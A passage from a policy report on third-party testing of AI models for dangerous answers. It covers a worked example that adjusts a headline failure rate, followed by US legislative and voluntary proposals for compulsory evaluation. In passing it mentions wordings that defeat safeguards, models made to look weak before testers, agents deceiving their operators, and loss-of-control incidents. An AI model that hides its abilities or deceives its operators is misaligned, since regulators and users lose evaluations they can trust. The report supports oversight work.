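Giving every model the same computing budget is easy to defend, but it may suit some models better than others. Doing whatever works best for each model is closer to what a determined attacker would do, but the result then depends on how long the tester's staff keep trying. The tester can combine the two by first giving every model the same staff hours, attempts and tokens, then reporting the results of any extra effort separately.

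Testing effort can differ between models for practical reasons. On Chatbot Arena, where a model's rating becomes more precise with more contests, the most frequently shown models from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, ten times the highest share for a model from the research institute Allen AI.

The hypothetical tester tried three wordings of each request on most models, but only one on E and G because their services limited how fast it could send messages. With three wordings for every model, E's rate rises from 5% to 9% and G's from 9% to 15%, which puts the average between 6.4% and 8.9%.

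### Step 7: Set the publication rules first

Before testing, the tester should publish the headline measure, the list of models, the release date and the kinds of detail it will withhold. Naming developers is most useful to buyers, but a tester may have to accept a delay or an alias to get a reluctant developer to take part. Developers should have time to correct factual errors, but no veto. If a wording defeats a safeguard, the tester can keep that wording secret for a fixed period, such as 90 days, while the developer fixes the fault.

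Developers may also want to remove trade secrets from a tester's report. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, discusses the same problem in developers' own safety reports. She proposes that a regulator receive a confidential full copy and that somebody be assigned to settle disputes about deletions. This arrangement would work for testers' reports too.

This step determines which of the programme's figures the public sees, but doesn't change any of them. Without a rule, the tester could still announce 3.0%, or drop H and present the average of the other seven, 7.3%, as if it covered the whole market.

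### Step 8: Check against real use

Incident reports are easy to collect, but their number depends partly on who bothers to report. A random sample of real conversations is more reliable but more intrusive. The tester should use the reports to look for kinds of failure that the test missed, and ask willing developers to let independent reviewers read a sample of conversations on the developer's premises, with names removed.

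If one conversation in 10,000 contains a dangerous request, reviewers would have to read six million to find 600. So they need software to pick out conversations to review, and it will miss some of the best-disguised requests, which may be the most likely to succeed.

Developers A, D and E agree to take part. Their models answered 60 of 600 real dangerous requests, or 10%, while the test results predict 8%. The margin of error is about 2.4 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The three volunteers also can't represent all eight developers. The tester publishes the 10% figure beside the headline and leaves the range unchanged.

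### The headline after each correction

| After this step | Average rate of dangerous answers | Range with sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Original announcement, six developers | 3.0% | 2.3% to 3.7% |
| 1. List all eight developers | 2.3% to 7.3% | 1.7% to 7.8% |
| 2. Buy access to G | 3.4% to 5.9% | 2.8% to 6.5% |
| 3. Retest D's released version | 4.4% to 6.9% | 3.7% to 7.6% |
| 4. Count all F's attempts | 4.5% to 7.0% | 3.8% to 7.7% |
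| 5. Use new requests | 5.1% to 7.6% | 4.4% to 8.4% |
| 6. Make an equal effort | 6.4% to 8.9% | 5.5% to 9.7% |
| 7 and 8. Publication rules and real use | No change | No change |

H alone accounts for 2.5 points of the final range, while sampling error adds less than a point at either end. If D had tightened its filter before release instead of loosening it, the third step would have lowered the average.

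The next table gives the main cost of each step and a sign that it is failing.

| Step | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List | A few days' work every quarter | Incident reports name a popular model that is not on the list |
| 2. Both versions | Subscriptions, and staff time to replace closed accounts | Accounts that the developer can link to the tester get safer answers than others |
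| 3. Versions | Monthly checks and repeated full tests | Scores change while the model's name stays the same |
| 4. Attempts | Up to three full tests per developer | A winning version does clearly worse when the tester repeats the test |
| 5. New items | Specialists to write and check several hundred requests | Models do much better on old requests than on new ones of equal difficulty |
| 6. Effort | Skilled staff and computing, with 8,400 conversations per round for seven models | Scores are still rising when the budget runs out, or outsiders quickly do better |
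| 7. Publication | Legal review, and the loss of some volunteers | The headline measure changes after the scores arrive |
| 8. Real use | Reviewers whom developers trust with private conversations | Most reported incidents are of a kind the test does not cover |

### Who proposes what

Two of the companies that would face compulsory tests have asked for them. In June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* proposed making a stronger CAISI the government's main institution for frontier safety and requiring the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, as Khan points out.

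A week later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests by qualified third parties. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could accelerate these risks. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, in a system similar to aircraft inspections. Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Whatever Anthropic's motives, a test that costs every developer the same amount places the greatest burden on the smallest developers.

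Warner's Secure AI Act, like OpenAI's plan, would let the developer decide whether to release a model. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that developers would have to give the NSA access at least 21 days before putting a model on the market, including its weights and the software needed to run it. The NSA would then give advice, which the developer could ignore. A developer that withheld access would be fined at least $100,000 a day, which a company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about every five minutes. Hawley's bill, which would put the Department of Energy in charge of testing, sets the minimum fine at $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

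Other members of Congress would share the work with private testers or give the government more power. The FRONTIER Act would have an under secretary license independent verification organisations. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, praised its "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. In September, Senate negotiators wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework calls for continuous testing by government and third parties. An aide told Roll Call that tests involving biological and nuclear weapons might need national security experts, while outside testers might be better at checking whether AI agents deceive their operators (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*,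 2026).

The White House prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 it published an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a plan that focuses on independent audits and internal controls. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation that is "in many ways a positive step" (Londoño (2026), *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). On the same day as the accord, Senator Ted Cruz blocked another of Warner's AI safety bills by objecting to its passage by unanimous consent (Belmore (2026), *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

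### What compulsion would gain and lose

Compulsory access matters most for unreleased models, because testers can't reach them through an ordinary account. It would also reduce the uncertainty left by non-participants like H. If H had to take part and answered 6% of the requests, the average would be 7.1%, with an interval of 6.2% to 8.0% instead of 5.5% to 9.7%. In a September letter to the Senate, a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen said that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

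Supporters of voluntary agreements can point out that the White House accord brought in Meta and Nvidia, which were missing from CAISI's announcements, while Congress was still arguing. But promising audits does not give public testers access to a model. Voluntary arrangements can also be unpredictable. Warner and four other Democratic senators complained in August about opaque standards for judging a model's risk, according to Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

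Trade secrets are a better objection to handing over weights than to testing itself. A government copy of a model is one more copy that a spy could steal. But a tester with its own copy can keep its requests secret, choose its own settings and check the files against a later release. For most models, access through the developer's computers is probably enough. The tester could demand weights only when testing for the most dangerous abilities, and only if it can protect them at least as well as the developer does.

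Dangerous findings are hard to report under either system. A public report should not explain how a model helped to design a weapon, but if the whole result is classified, buyers and legislators learn nothing from it. In most cases the tester can publish the score, the model version and the number of attempts, and keep the method secret.

Requiring tests does little good if CAISI can't keep up with new releases. It completed more than 40 evaluations in the 21 months to May 2026, or about 23 a year. Khan counts roughly five frontier labs. If each released six major models or updates a year, CAISI would need to do 30 evaluations a year. At its past pace, about a quarter of them would miss the deadline, and under OpenAI's plan the developers could release those models anyway. This is a rough estimate, because some of CAISI's evaluations may have been much smaller than others.

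The best argument for voluntary agreements is that developers may share more when they have less to fear. They already give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards, and their engineers can explain failures that would puzzle an outsider. A company that expects a ban may have its lawyers answer questions instead. But voluntary cooperation has limits too. In its letter, the coalition accuses AI companies of not having been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. A law could encourage candour by punishing developers for concealing problems but not for reporting them.

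A power to block releases would give developers more incentive to make a model look weak. A tester that cannot yet check versions or bring out a model's full abilities would often block the wrong models. The advantage of Amodei's plan is that a bad result would have consequences, whereas under Warner's a developer could receive a warning and release the model the next day. It would make sense to compel access first, then add a power to block releases for risks that testers have learned to measure reliably.

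### What a tester can do without new law

The tester in the invented programme needed no legal powers to replace its 3.0% figure with a range of 6.4% to 8.9%. Only H remained inaccessible. A tester can choose its own requests, limits, effort and headline measure, although it may have to renegotiate existing agreements before it can publish everything.

| Task | Minimum without new law | What legal powers would add | Closest proposal |
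|---|---|---|---|
| List the models | Compile a public list and record who declined | A compulsory register | Secure AI Act |
| Get access | Test volunteers' models, downloadable weights and public services | Unreleased models from developers that decline | Secure AI Act and OpenAI's plan |
| Match versions | Record settings and repeat a small test monthly | The files, and reports on major changes | Secure AI Act for files, FRONTIER Act for reports |
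| Count attempts | Cap and publish attempts on its own test | Inspection of developers' private records | Perhaps the FRONTIER Act's independent verification |
| Renew items, equalise effort and set publication rules | All of it, within existing agreements | Little | None needed |
| Check real use | Read public reports and ask for samples | Compulsory incident reports | FRONTIER Act and Cantwell's framework |

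A legislature could also void contract terms that forbid testing, which would let H's customers help the tester.

Compulsory incident reporting requires an agreed definition of an incident. Khan notes that "critical" cyber incidents still have no settled definition four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents. California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws that cover incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

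Congress might override those laws. Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal law must override them because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. The coalition wants states to keep the right to go further than Congress. Khan worries that if the override came before CAISI had working methods, neither the state nor the federal system would function for a while. Congress could avoid that gap by delaying any override until the federal tests were running.
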